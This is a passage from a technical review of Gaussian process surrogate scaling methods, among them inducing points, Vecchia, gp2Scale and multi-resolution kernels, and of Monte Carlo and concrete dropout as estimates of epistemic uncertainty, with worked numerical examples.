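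In *Tensor-variate Gaussian process regression for efficient emulation of complex systems*, Semochkina, Jackson and Woods (2025) extend this structure to outputs with any number of grid dimensions. One of their test cases is an influenza simulator that computes the number of infections in each urban area at each time. They show that two established methods are special cases of the same model. An outer product emulator includes correlations between the outputs. A parallel partial emulator treats the outputs as independent but uses the same kernel parameters for all of them, so one factorisation of the matrix $K$ can be used for every output.

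Their formulas also show the effect of assuming separability. Apart from any fitted trend, the prediction for a new input is a weighted sum of the training series, with the same weights at every time step. The variance is a product of one factor for the input and one for the output. If the early part of an epidemic depends smoothly on the inputs and the later part is very sensitive to them, the same length-scales must be used for both, and the error bars are likely to be too wide early on and too narrow later.

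*A representation theorem for stochastic processes with separable covariance functions* (2017) calls the assumption of a separable covariance "highly restrictive". It amounts to judging that the product of a function of the input and a function of the output location could approximate the simulator. Such a product poorly approximates an epidemic whose peak moves to a different week as the inputs change. The paper accepts that the assumption is harmless in many applications. *Multivariate Gaussian process emulation for multifidelity computer models with high-dimensional spatial outputs* (2026) offers both a separable model and a non-separable alternative, which writes each output field as a weighted sum of basis functions and models the weights with Gaussian processes. The matrix for each weight then grows with the number of runs, not the number of grid points.

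### Near-duplicate runs

Adding runs in the same region makes the matrix larger and places the inputs closer together. Two almost identical inputs give two almost identical rows, which make the matrix nearly impossible to invert accurately. The condition number, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, measures roughly how much the calculation can magnify rounding errors.

For noise-free runs and a squared-exponential kernel with unit signal variance, two runs 0.01 length-scales apart give a kernel matrix with a condition number of about 40,000. A third run at the same spacing raises it to about 900 million. Single-precision arithmetic, which graphics processors handle fastest, keeps about seven significant digits, too few to solve that system reliably. Double precision keeps about 16, but a few more closely spaced runs would make that insufficient too. Gravely and colleagues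 reached the single-precision limit with 10,000 examples of a function of one input and had to repeat that fit in double precision.

The usual remedy is to add the small constant described earlier to the diagonal, where it acts as a noise variance. In the three-run example, a value of $10^{-6}$ lowers the condition number to about three million, but the surrogate no longer passes exactly through the simulator's outputs. Larger training sets may need much more noise, which can make the error bars too wide. In *Exact Gaussian Processes on a Million Data Points*, Wang, Pleiss and colleagues (2019) set a minimum noise level of 0.1 for a data set of 1.3 million household electricity records, after scaling the outputs to a standard deviation of 1. If 0.1 is a variance, no error bar for a new observation can fall below 0.32, although the model's typical error was 0.055.

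### Approximating the matrix

Most remedies avoid the factorisation by ignoring part of the matrix, summarising it or solving its linear system approximately. The table below gives rough operation counts for a million training examples, excluding kernel evaluations.

| Method | Assumed setting | Leading cost | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cholesky factorisation | none | $n^3/3$ | 3.3 × 10¹⁷ |
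| Conjugate gradients | 100 iterations | $2n^2$ per iteration | 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| Inducing points | $m$ = 1,000 points | $nm^2$ | 10¹² |
| Vecchia approximation | $c$ = 30 neighbours | $nc^3/3$ | 9 × 10⁹ |

Inducing points are a small set of $m$ stand-in inputs through which the model summarises its data. The approximation replaces the full kernel matrix by

$$K \approx K_{nm}\, K_{mm}^{-1}\, K_{mn},$$

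where $K_{nm}$ contains the kernel values between the training inputs and the inducing points, $K_{mn}$ is its transpose, and $K_{mm}$ contains the values among the inducing points. In 2009 Michalis Titsias proposed choosing their positions by variational inference, so that they move to where the function needs them. Hensman and Fusi (2013), in *Gaussian Processes for Big Data*, rearranged the calculation so that it can process the data in small batches, which made data sets with millions of points feasible.

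Approximating the matrix with $m$ inducing points loses local detail. The approximate matrix has rank at most $m$, so a function with more than $m$ independent wiggles comes out too smooth. When Wang and colleagues increased the number of inducing points on two data sets, the error levelled off well above that of a Gaussian process with the full matrix.

Their own method uses the full matrix without factorising or storing it. It relies on conjugate gradients, an iterative solver that repeatedly improves an initial guess at the solution. Each iteration only needs the product of the matrix with a vector, which the software can compute a few rows at a time, discarding each block after use. Memory then grows with $n$ instead of $n^2$, and several graphics processors can share the work. The number of iterations depends on the condition number, so near-duplicate runs slow the method down.

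Wang and colleagues trained on the 1.3 million electricity records in 72 minutes, using eight V100 graphics processors. They saved time by first fitting the hyperparameters to 10,000 of the records, then taking only three optimisation steps on the full set. Preparing for predictions took another 3.4 hours. After that, a single processor computed 1,000 means and variances in under a second.

They compared this model with two inducing-point methods, using 512 and 1,024 points, on 12 data sets. The full model had the smallest error on 10 of the 12. Its error on one set of road data was 0.10, against 0.66 and 0.48 for the approximations. On three data sets where they varied the amount of training data, the full model beat both approximations even with less than a quarter of the data. But its log-likelihood, which also depends on the error bars, was the best on only 5 of the 12. The noise floor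 probably explains this for the electricity records, but it can't explain some of the other cases, such as a set of 40,708 examples on which the full model had a slightly smaller error and a clearly worse log-likelihood. These results are good evidence that inducing points reduce accuracy, but weak evidence that they make the error bars worse.

Methods based on neighbours exploit the fact that distant examples often add little once the close ones are known. The Vecchia approximation, which dates from 1988, puts the training examples in order and writes their joint probability density as a chain:

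$$p(y_1, \dots, y_n) \approx \prod_{i=1}^{n} p\big(y_i \mid \text{at most } c \text{ nearby earlier outputs}\big).$$

The exact formula conditions each output on all the earlier ones. Conditioning on only 30 neighbours keeps the matrix in each factor small, so the total computation grows in proportion to $n$. The approximation loses any long-range dependence that the chosen neighbours don't capture, and it tends to need more neighbours as the number of inputs grows.

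A more drastic option is to fit a separate small Gaussian process for each prediction. *Emulation strategies for Bayesian inference of regional left ventricle material parameters* (2026) compares this with inducing points for a heart model trained on several thousand simulations. The local version uses only the simulations whose outputs lie nearest to the output of interest, so it can adapt to local features of the function, but its predictions can jump when the set of neighbours changes. The inducing-point version gives one coherent posterior with a variance that changes smoothly. It is also trained only once, which matters for Markov chain Monte Carlo because that may need thousands of predictions.

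### Kernels that produce zeros

The squared-exponential kernel never reaches zero. At a distance of five length-scales it is still about 0.000004, and the software has to store that value. A compactly supported kernel is exactly zero beyond a chosen distance, so most of the matrix may be zeros, which the computer can skip.

Noack and colleagues build gp2Scale, first released in December 2025, on such kernels. Some have the varying length-scales described earlier, and others let selected groups of distant points remain correlated. The software divides the training set into blocks and sends pairs of blocks to different graphics processors. Each processor computes the covariances between its two blocks and returns only the non-zero ones, which a central computer assembles into a sparse matrix and solves with. The processors must evaluate all $n^2$ entries because nobody knows in advance which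 are zero. In a test with 200,000 points on 16 A100 processors, this evaluation took 10.2 of the 11.1 seconds needed for one training step. The method removes the cubic computation and the quadratic storage, but it still requires quadratic computation, which it spreads over more hardware.

The largest test used 10 million temperature records from across the United States, so the kernel matrix had $10^{14}$ entries. Each training step took 477 seconds on 1,024 A100 processors. Noack and colleagues ran about 500 steps on a subset of a million records and 100 on the full set, and estimate that a complete run would take about a week. The root-mean-square error was 2.8509, compared with 2.8602 for a Vecchia approximation with 10 neighbours, which took 5.2 hours on a single processor core.

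That 0.3% improvement took vastly more computing and comes from one run of each method. The model had not finished training, so a full run might do better. It also used the paper's simplest kernel, which is stationary, so the more flexible kernels were not tested at this scale. Most importantly for a surrogate with error bars, Noack and colleagues report no score for the uncertainty on this data set.

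The case for gp2Scale is stronger on smaller, irregular data. With 20,000 points of US topography, its error was 136, compared with 150 for Vecchia and 206 for the best of the other approximations. It also had the best continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), at 64 compared with 78 for Vecchia. CRPS measures how far the whole predictive distribution lies from the true value, so lower is better. gp2Scale took about an hour on 15 A100 processors, while Vecchia took eight minutes on one core.

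A one-dimensional demonstration in the same paper is less convincing. Noack and colleagues report that the approximations smoothed away rapid oscillations and overestimated the uncertainty. However, one approximation had only 10 inducing points for a function with about 64 oscillations per unit of input, so it could hardly have avoided these errors.

For simulators with many inputs, the main difficulty is likely to be finding any zeros in the covariance matrix. Points in a high-dimensional space are far apart, so the kernel needs a wide radius to connect each point to any others, and a wide radius leaves few zeros. On house-price data with eight inputs, Noack and colleagues found the Vecchia approximation hard to outperform.

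### A dense matrix with a sparse description

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive multi-resolution Gaussian processes*, avoid the quadratic computation as well. They place one bump-shaped function on each training input. A few bumps are wide enough to cover the whole input region, and the rest become narrower as they fill the gaps between the earlier ones. If $\phi_j(x)$ is the height of bump $j$ at $x$, the kernel is

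$$k(x, x') = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \phi_j(x)\, \phi_j(x').$$

The kernel matrix has few zeros because the widest bumps overlap almost everything. But most bumps are narrow, so most of the overlaps between them are zero, and a matrix identity lets the software work with these overlaps instead of the covariances between data points. The method also shrinks some bumps to fit inside a single part of the input region, which keeps the calculation fast in several dimensions. The computation needed for training then grows roughly as $n \log^2 n$.

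On 16 ordinary processors, a million examples took 20 to 26 seconds and 11.5 GB of memory, and six million took about three minutes and 110 GB. The training data came from formulas with up to four inputs, not from a simulator. The times include no hyperparameter search, because the user sets the widths of the bumps by hand. For one smooth function of two inputs, lowering the width factor from 4 to 3 cut the CRPS from 0.345 to 0.035.

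With $n$ bumps and $n$ noise-free outputs, the data determine every weight, so the model's epistemic uncertainty is zero everywhere, even in large gaps between the data. Cao and colleagues therefore add one more function, which is zero at the training inputs and rises with distance from them, and use its square as the epistemic variance. The user chooses how quickly the function rises, and they acknowledge that the resulting variance may be inaccurate.

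A single random weight multiplies the added function, so epistemic errors at any two new inputs are also perfectly correlated under the model. If we compared two car shapes equally far from the training data, the model would give no epistemic uncertainty for the difference between them.

### What "exact" means

All three of these large-scale methods are called "exact", but in different senses. Wang and colleagues use the full matrix of a standard kernel and solve to a tolerance that the user can tighten. They needed a relative residual of 0.01 or less for good predictions but allowed a residual as large as the outputs themselves during training. Noack and colleagues call a method exact if it takes into account the full data set and all its covariances, though they choose a kernel that makes most of those covariances zero. Cao and colleagues mean exact inference in the model they construct,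 and they say this isn't exact inference for a Gaussian process with a common kernel.

So an "exact" method can still use a worse kernel than an approximate one. Cao and colleagues compared their model with a Vecchia method on eight functions, with 100,000 training examples for each, and Vecchia was slightly more accurate on most of them. They attribute this to its kernel, which has a separate fitted length-scale for each input. In the earlier two-point example, changing only the length-scale changed the error bar more than fivefold. For a surrogate, approximate inference with a well-chosen kernel may often be a better choice than exact inference with a worse one.

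### Keeping the training set small

When each simulation is expensive, it makes more sense to choose the runs carefully than to prepare for a million of them. A Gaussian process can guide the choice, because its variance shows where it has the least information. Scheidegger describes the procedure, called Bayesian active learning: fit a Gaussian process to a few initial runs, find the input with the highest value of a selection score, run the simulator there, refit and repeat. The score is

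$$U(x) = w_{\mathrm{obj}}\, \mu(x) + \frac{w_{\mathrm{var}}}{2} \log \sigma^2(x).$$

The first weight favours inputs with a high predicted output, and the second favours uncertain ones. If the surrogate has to be accurate everywhere, the user can set the first weight to zero and always pick the most uncertain input.

Gravely and colleagues used this rule to predict the mass of a star's iron core from its initial mass. They started with 17 equally spaced simulations, added 48 one at a time, and compared the result with 65 equally spaced simulations. The average width of the 95% band was 0.119 for the actively chosen set and 0.159 for the equally spaced set. The latter was about 4% wider than the band from the original 17 simulations. This can happen when new simulations reveal variation that the first ones missed, because refitting the hyperparameters then widens the band.

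The comparison uses only the width of the band, and a narrower band is better only if it still contains the true values at the stated rate. Many of the added runs were also at the two ends of the mass range, where a Gaussian process has neighbours on only one side. Repeating a deterministic simulation at the same input adds no information, but it can lower the fitted noise variance and so narrow the band without improving the prediction. A minimum distance between runs would prevent these repeats and also help lower the condition number.

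Reducing the number of inputs can also reduce the number of runs needed. The active-subspace method averages products of the output's gradients over the input space to find the few combinations of inputs that affect the output most, then fits the Gaussian process to those combinations alone. Scheidegger reports an economic growth model with 500 inputs for which a single combination was enough. The method fails if the output depends about equally on all its inputs, and computing the gradients takes extra work. By Scheidegger's rule of thumb, 16 inputs call for 32 to 160 gradients. If the simulator can't supply derivatives, each gradient takes 17 runs, for a total of 544 to 2,720 runs, which is more than the whole set of 500 cars.

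With active choice, the time to refit the model matters relative to the time to run one more simulation. Gravely and colleagues assumed that a simulation takes 30 minutes and estimated how many runs the model could be fitted to before a fit took longer than that. The number was about 20,000 for standard software and one input, and they extrapolated to more than 100,000 for an iterative solver and five inputs. Both are far more runs than is realistic for their simulator, since 20,000 would take 10,000 hours.

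## How does Monte Carlo dropout get a spread of predictions from one network?

Monte Carlo dropout (MC dropout) estimates epistemic uncertainty as the variance of repeated predictions, each made with a different random part of the network switched off. Unlike a Gaussian process, the network does not store its training examples, so the compute needed for a prediction does not depend on how many there were.

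### Dropout in training

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a non-linear activation function to it. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced dropout in 2012 to reduce overfitting, in which a network fits its training examples closely but predicts new ones badly. For each training example, the software draws a new random mask that sets each unit to zero with probability $r$, the dropout rate. It uses this mask to compute both the prediction and the resulting weight changes. Gal (2016), in *Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, describes dropout as an ad hoc technique that its inventors motivated with an analogy to sexual reproduction rather than with theory.

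Removing units during training would lower the average signal, so software often multiplies the outputs of the remaining units by $1/(1-r)$, where $r$ is the dropout rate. After training, users normally turn dropout off, and a single forward pass through the whole network gives a prediction without an error bar.

### Leaving dropout on

Gal and Ghahramani (2016), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving dropout on when the network makes predictions. For a new input $x$, the software makes $T$ forward passes, each with a fresh mask. If $f_t(x)$ is the output of pass $t$, the prediction and its epistemic variance are

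$$\bar f(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x), \qquad s^2(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x)^2 - \bar f(x)^2.$$

Consider a network whose output is the sum of the contributions from two hidden units, 1.0 and 0.5. The dropout rate is 0.1, and the software rescales the units it keeps by 1/0.9. There are four possible masks:

| Units kept | Probability | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.81 | 1.5/0.9 = 1.667 |
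| Only the larger | 0.09 | 1.0/0.9 = 1.111 |
| Only the smaller | 0.09 | 0.5/0.9 = 0.556 |
| Neither | 0.01 | 0 |

The mean over the four masks is 1.5, the same as the output without dropout. The variance is 0.139, so the standard deviation is 0.37. The mask that removes only the larger unit accounts for 58% of this variance but occurs in 9% of passes, which is one reason the choice of $T$ matters.

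When dropout affects only the last hidden layer, as here, the variance has a simple formula. If the contributions are $c_1, c_2, \dots$, it is

$$\frac{r}{1-r}\sum_i c_i^2.$$

With the same two contributions, a dropout rate of 0.5 would give a variance of 1.25, nine times the variance at $r = 0.1$. If the output of 1.5 were divided evenly among 100 units, the variance at $r = 0.1$ would fall to 0.0025. The spread therefore depends on the dropout rate and on how the network divides its output among its units, both of which can change without changing the prediction.

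In a deeper network, the masks act before further non-linear functions, so the average prediction over many passes can differ from the prediction of a single pass with dropout off. Gal found that the single pass approximated the average poorly when a network had dropout after its convolution layers, which process images patch by patch.

Each mask turns the network into one complete function, which can be useful for a surrogate with many outputs. If a network predicts the pressure at every point on a car's surface, an engineer can calculate the drag from each pass and take the variance of the $T$ drag values, as *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* does. This preserves the correlations between errors at different points, whereas adding up a separate error bar for each point would lose them. Using the same masks for two car shapes would similarly give an error bar for the difference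 in their drag.

### The link to Bayesian inference

The textbook account in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) treats each pass as one sample from an approximate posterior. Gal and Ghahramani (2015) give the full argument for this, starting from a Gaussian process, in an appendix to their paper.

They build a kernel from an activation function $g$ by averaging over random weights $w$ and a random offset $b$:

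$$k(x,x') = \int p(w)\,p(b)\; g(w^\top x + b)\; g(w^\top x' + b)\; dw\, db.$$

Replacing the integral with an average over $J$ random draws of $w$ and $b$ gives an approximate kernel. A Gaussian process with this kernel is equivalent to a network with independent Gaussian output weights and one hidden layer of $J$ units, one for each draw. A deep Gaussian process, in which the output of one Gaussian process is the input to the next, extends this to more layers. The result is a network with random weights, and the remaining task is to find their posterior.

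That posterior is intractable, so they use variational inference. Their family of approximate distributions sets whole columns of each weight matrix to zero at random. For layer $k$, a random weight matrix is

$$W_k = M_k\,\mathrm{diag}(z_k),$$

where $M_k$ is a matrix of ordinary numbers that training adjusts. Each entry of $z_k$ is 0 with probability $r$ and 1 otherwise. A zero removes all the weights leading out of one unit, which has the same effect as dropping that unit. A layer with 1,000 units has $2^{1000}$ possible masks, but they all share the same $M_k$.

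Training should now maximise the ELBO. Its expected-fit term is an average over all masks, which can't be calculated for a large network. Instead, the software estimates it by drawing one mask for each training example. The estimate is noisy but correct on average, so repeated small steps can still approach the same optimum.

Assume that the outputs contain Gaussian noise with variance $1/\tau$, and that each weight has a Gaussian prior with variance $1/\ell^2$. The parameter $\tau$ is called the precision. The prior length-scale $\ell$ plays a similar role to a kernel's length-scale, because a large value favours small weights and slowly varying functions. With $n$ training examples, changing the sign of the estimated ELBO and dividing by $n\tau$ gives, apart from constants and the terms for the offsets,

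$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tfrac{1}{2}\big(y_i - f_i(x_i)\big)^2 + \frac{(1-r)\,\ell^2}{2n\tau}\sum_k \|M_k\|^2,$$

where $f_i$ is the network with the mask drawn for example $i$. This is the usual loss for training with dropout: half the mean squared error plus weight decay, a penalty $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights. The two are identical if

$$\lambda = \frac{(1-r)\,\ell^2}{2n\tau}.$$

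So ordinary training with dropout and weight decay is a form of variational inference, and a network already trained this way needs no retraining. Gal derives the same result from a network with Gaussian priors on its weights, without using a Gaussian process.

The match relies on an approximation. A distribution concentrated on isolated points has an infinite divergence from a continuous Gaussian prior, so Gal and Ghahramani replace the points with extremely narrow Gaussians and assume many hidden units. *Deep Insights*, a later chapter of Gal's thesis, avoids the infinite divergence by using a discrete prior over the numbers a computer can represent.

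The argument also assumes dropout before every layer of weights. Many networks use it only near the output, which amounts to treating the earlier weights as known exactly. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) point out in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation* that even with dropout before every layer, researchers disagree about whether the result should be called Bayesian.

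### Adding the noise

The spread across passes leaves out the noise in the outputs. The variance for a new observation is

$$\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) \approx \frac{1}{\tau} + s^2(x).$$

The term $1/\tau$ is the aleatoric part, and it is the same at every input. Rearranging the condition for weight decay gives

$$\tau = \frac{(1-r)\,\ell^2}{2n\lambda}.$$

This formula is easy to misread because the meaning of $p$ varies between sources. Gal and Ghahramani write $p$ in place of $1-r$, so their $p$ is the probability of keeping a unit. Gal's thesis mostly uses $p$ for the probability of dropping one, as do many software packages. The formula also depends on how the loss is defined and how the units are rescaled. If the software multiplies the kept units by $1/(1-r)$, its stored weights are $1-r$ times those in $M_k$, so the same $\lambda$ corresponds to a different $\tau$.

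The next table shows the effect for 500 examples, a dropout rate of 0.1, a weight decay of 0.0001 and a length-scale of 1.

| Convention | Formula for τ | τ | Noise standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the squared error, no rescaling | $(1-r)\ell^2/(2n\lambda)$ | 9.0 | 0.33 |
| Half the squared error, kept units rescaled | $\ell^2/(2n\lambda(1-r))$ | 11.1 | 0.30 |
| Full squared error, kept units rescaled | $\ell^2/(n\lambda(1-r))$ | 22.2 | 0.21 |
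| Drop rate used for p by mistake | $r\ell^2/(2n\lambda)$ | 1.0 | 1.00 |

Confusing the two meanings of $p$ makes the noise three times too large. With the correct value for half the squared error and rescaled units, the noise variance is 0.09. Adding it to the variance of 0.139 from the two-unit example gives a total standard deviation of 0.48.

In the formula, the noise depends on the user's choice of $\ell$ as well as on the weight decay $\lambda$. Doubling $\ell$ while keeping $\lambda$ fixed multiplies $\tau$ by four. Users often try several values of $\tau$ and keep the one with the best log-likelihood on validation data (examples set aside from training). For this score, the predictive distribution is an equal mixture of $T$ Gaussians, one centred on the output of each pass, all with variance $1/\tau$.

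If the noise varies with the input, the network can have a second output that predicts the precision. For a single output variable, *Deep Insights* gives the loss for one example as

$$\frac{\tau}{2}\big(y - f(x)\big)^2 - \frac{1}{2}\log\tau.$$

Apart from a constant, this is the negative Gaussian log-likelihood. If the simulator is deterministic, the fitted "noise" can only be error in the surrogate.

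Gal and Ghahramani note that dropout's uncertainty is uncalibrated, since it depends on the activation function and the prior, just as a Gaussian process's depends on its kernel. They suggest comparing an error bar with those for other data. A standard deviation of 5 is a warning if almost all the others lie between 0.2 and 2, but not if they lie between 10 and 15.

### The original experiments

Gal and Ghahramani first tested extrapolation on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa, Hawaii. They trained networks with four or five hidden layers of 1,024 units and dropout rates of 0.1 or 0.2, then looked at predictions beyond the last training measurement. None of the models continued the seasonal cycle. At a point far beyond the training data, the network with dropout off confidently predicted a clearly wrong value. Turning dropout on did not correct the prediction,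 but it could make the error bar much wider.

How much the spread widened away from the data depended on the activation function. With ReLU, which returns zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, the spread grew with distance from the data. With tanh, which levels off at −1 and 1, the spread stayed bounded, and the plot shows eight standard deviations instead of two to make it visible. The paper attributes this difference to the kernels that the two functions imply.

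"Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation" used 1,000 forward passes for its plots, though 10 already gave a reasonable estimate. In networks with tanh activations, dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.2 led to almost the same spread by the end of training. In the two-unit example, raising the rate from 0.1 to 0.2 with the weights fixed would multiply the variance by 2.25, so training presumably adjusted the weights to compensate.

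The ReLU result comes from plots of one small data set and has not always appeared in other experiments. Djupskås and colleagues fitted smaller ReLU networks to artificial functions and found nearly the same spread everywhere, including in a gap in the training data where a Gaussian process's error bars widened.

The larger test covered ten standard regression data sets, including ones on house prices, concrete strength and the resistance of yacht hulls. Gal and Ghahramani compared dropout with an earlier variational method and with probabilistic backpropagation, which fits a Gaussian distribution to each weight. The networks had a single hidden layer, usually with 50 units, and dropout rates of only 0.05 or 0.005. They chose $\tau$ by log-likelihood on validation data and averaged most results over 20 random splits of the data.

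Dropout had the best log-likelihood on all ten sets. Except on the yacht data, its error was no higher than that of either other method. On Boston house prices, its log-likelihood was −2.46, against −2.57 for probabilistic backpropagation and −2.90 for the older variational method. The two better scores had standard errors of 0.06 and 0.09, so the gap between them is small on its own, but dropout's lead on all ten sets is stronger evidence.

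The length of training affected the scores as much as the choice of method did. Gal and Ghahramani trained the dropout networks for ten times as many passes through the data as probabilistic backpropagation used, because dropout networks converge more slowly, but the total running times were similar. In October 2016 they added results for another tenfold increase in training. For a dataset on the energy efficiency of buildings, dropout's log-likelihood was originally 0.05 higher than probabilistic backpropagation's. The longer training raised it by 0.27, and a second hidden layer raised it by another 0.24.

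They also repeated the Boston experiment with a dropout rate of zero, which makes all passes identical and leaves the constant $1/\tau$ as the only uncertainty. The log-likelihood was −2.59, almost as good as the −2.57 for probabilistic backpropagation, a specialised Bayesian method. Since the network had the same error bar for every house, this result suggests that the benchmark is a weak test of whether error bars are wide in the right places.

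### Learning the dropout rate

The spread depends on $r$, which the derivation takes as given. The usual way to choose it is a grid search, which trains a network for each candidate value and compares the results. *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) describes a search over dropout rates and weight decays. Accuracy was highest for dropout rates between 8% and 18%, and the rate chosen was 12.5%. Choosing by accuracy does not ensure good error bars, but a search by log-likelihood would test both. A grid search also becomes impractical if each layer has its own rate, since five candidates for each of six layers would require 15,625 training runs.

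In *Concrete Dropout*, Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) developed a way to learn all the dropout rates in a single training run. They argue that a fixed rate causes problems for uncertainty estimates as well as for computation. Epistemic uncertainty should shrink as data accumulate, but with a fixed rate the network can reduce the spread of its predictions only by making its weights smaller, and it needs those weights to fit the data.

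Their objective follows from the same ELBO, with the terms in $r$ that ordinary dropout can ignore put back in. For a batch of $B$ training examples, training minimises

$$-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\log p\big(y_i \mid f_i(x_i)\big) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_k\left[\frac{(1-r_k)\,\ell^2}{2}\|M_k\|^2 - J_k H(r_k)\right],$$

$$H(r) = -r\log r - (1-r)\log(1-r).$$

Here $r_k$ is the dropout rate applied to the $J_k$ inputs of layer $k$. The entropy $H$ is largest at $r = 0.5$, where the masks are most random, so this term pushes each rate towards one half. Fitting the data usually pushes the rates away from one half, because random masks make predictions less accurate.

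The balance depends on the amount of data. For a layer with 1,024 inputs, raising the dropout rate from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the entropy part of the objective by 0.75 with 500 examples but by only 0.004 with 100,000. Large networks with little data therefore tend to learn high dropout rates, and these rates fall as the training set grows. *Deep Insights* proves that for linear regression the optimal rate goes to zero with unlimited data.

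Training adjusts parameters by following derivatives, but a mask of zeros and ones jumps from one value to the other and has no useful derivative with respect to $r$. Gal and colleagues replace it with a smooth approximation based on the Concrete distribution, which gives the method its name. The software draws $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and calculates

$$d = \mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\frac{1}{t}\left[\log\frac{r}{1-r} + \log\frac{u}{1-u}\right]\right),$$

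where $\mathrm{sigmoid}(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$ and $t$ is a setting called the temperature, usually 0.1. It then multiplies the unit by $(1-d)/(1-r)$. A value of $d$ near 1 drops the unit, and a value near 0 keeps it. With $r = 0.1$, a draw of $u = 0.5$ gives a $d$ of practically zero, while $u = 0.95$ gives 0.999. Only about 5% of draws produce a value between 0.05 and 0.95, so the smooth mask behaves much like ordinary dropout.

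Gal and colleagues tested learned dropout rates on artificial data from a straight line plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. With 10 examples, the learned rates were near 0.5 in every layer, and with 10,000 they were between 0.2 and 0.4. As the data increased, the epistemic uncertainty fell and the estimated noise approached the true value. In a large network that labels objects in street scenes, the learned rates gave slightly better accuracy and calibration than a hand-tuned rate of 0.2. The starting values of the rates made little difference.

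On nine regression benchmarks, concrete dropout had a better log-likelihood than two-layer networks with ordinary, hand-tuned dropout on four data sets and a worse one on five, though the difference on Boston house prices was only 0.01. These results required a separate final step to fit $\tau$, without which concrete dropout beat ordinary dropout on only one data set. Its clearer benefit is that it needs one training run instead of a search over dropout rates.

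A higher ELBO also does not always mean a better dropout rate. In experiments with a four-layer network, *Deep Insights* found that the ELBO and the test log-likelihood rose together when $\tau$ was 20 or 50. When $\tau$ was 10, a rate of 0.5 had a higher ELBO than no dropout but a worse test log-likelihood, possibly because the entropy term dominates when there are too few data for the size of the network. With 50 million training examples, the ELBO and the log-likelihood agreed again at $\tau = 10$.

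*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* applies concrete dropout to large engineering surrogates, starting every dropout rate at 0.05 and learning the rates together with the weights. It uses a simpler objective than the original, the mean squared error minus 0.0001 times the sum of the entropies. Because that coefficient does not contain $n$, adding simulations does not automatically weaken the push towards a rate of 0.5, whereas it would in the full derivation. The error bars include only the spread across passes and not $1/\tau$, so they may need rescaling on held-out simulations before an engineer can read them as prediction intervals.

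## Does the spread from dropout measure what the model does not know?

The spread across forward passes measures how much a network's output changes when units are dropped at random. It is a good estimate of epistemic uncertainty only if training makes that change small where the data determine the output and large where they don't. Four published objections give reason to doubt that training does this reliably, though each has at least a partial answer.

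### Repeated data and the dropout rate

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove that dropout's spread can ignore extra evidence completely. Their lemma covers any network whose training minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{\text{masks}}\big[L(y_i, f(x_i))\big] + R(\theta),$$

where $L$ is the loss on one example and $R(\theta)$ is a penalty on the weights, such as weight decay. Suppose an engineer copies every training example. The sum doubles and so does $n$, so the objective is the same as before. It has the same minimum, and at a fixed dropout rate the predictions have the same distribution. In Bayesian inference, a second set of independent measurements with the same values would square the likelihood and narrow the posterior.

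Osband and colleagues call their lemma "somewhat contrived". For a deterministic simulator, ignoring duplicates is correct, because a repeated run adds no information. The lemma is a problem when the outputs are noisy, because repeated runs then add information.

One reply is that the lemma holds the weight decay penalty fixed. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, note that for a fixed prior, the Bayesian derivation of dropout requires weight decay to decrease as the dataset grows. An engineer who follows the derivation would halve the weight decay after duplicating the data, and halving it changes the objective.

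That does not fix the spread, as a very simple network shows. In an appendix to *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Osband and colleagues use dropout to estimate the mean of a set of noisy numbers. The network adds up $J$ units, each of which contributes the same weight $w$ if the mask keeps it. With a dropout rate of $r$, the mean prediction is $J(1-r)w$ and the variance is $Jr(1-r)w^2$, so

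$$\frac{\text{standard deviation}}{\text{mean}} = \sqrt{\frac{r}{J(1-r)}}.$$

The ratio doesn't include the number of examples, their noise or the weight decay. Reducing the weight decay lets the weights grow slightly, which slightly widens the spread.

Verdoja and Kyrki (2021), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, trained this network with 500 units on 3,200 numbers with a mean of 10. The formula gives a variance of 0.050 for a dropout rate of 0.2 and 0.199 for a rate of 0.5. For these two rates, they measured variances of 0.058 and 0.214 when the numbers had a standard deviation of 1, and 0.076 and 0.249 when it was 10. They attribute the differences from the formula to sampling noise. The exact posterior for the mean would have a standard deviation of 0.018 for the cleaner data and 0.177 for the noisier data. By the formula, dropout at a rate of 0.2 gives a standard deviation of about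 0.22 for both, which is 13 times too wide for the cleaner data and slightly too wide for the noisier data.

The stronger reply is to learn the dropout rate, as Gal and colleagues do with concrete dropout. Osband and colleagues answer that learning the rate improves the approximation but gives no guarantee of how fast it approaches exact inference or how large its error is.

The same 500-unit network shows how large the error can be. To match the exact posterior, $r/(1-r)$ would have to equal $J/(n\tau\bar y^2)$, where $\bar y$ is the average of the data and $1/\tau$ is the noise variance. The rate would therefore have to fall roughly in proportion to $1/n$. Minimising the full concrete dropout objective, and ignoring a tiny contribution from the weight penalty, gives a different condition:

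$$\log\frac{1-r}{r} = \frac{n\,\tau\,\bar y^2}{2J^2(1-r)^2}.$$

Once $n$ is large, this rate falls exponentially. The table assumes a mean of 10 and a noise standard deviation of 1.

| Training examples | Exact posterior (standard deviation) | Dropout, rate fixed at 0.2 | Learned rate | Dropout, learned rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,200 | 0.018 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 32,000 | 0.0056 | 0.22 | 0.0016 | 0.018 |
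| 100,000 | 0.0032 | 0.22 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.00002 |

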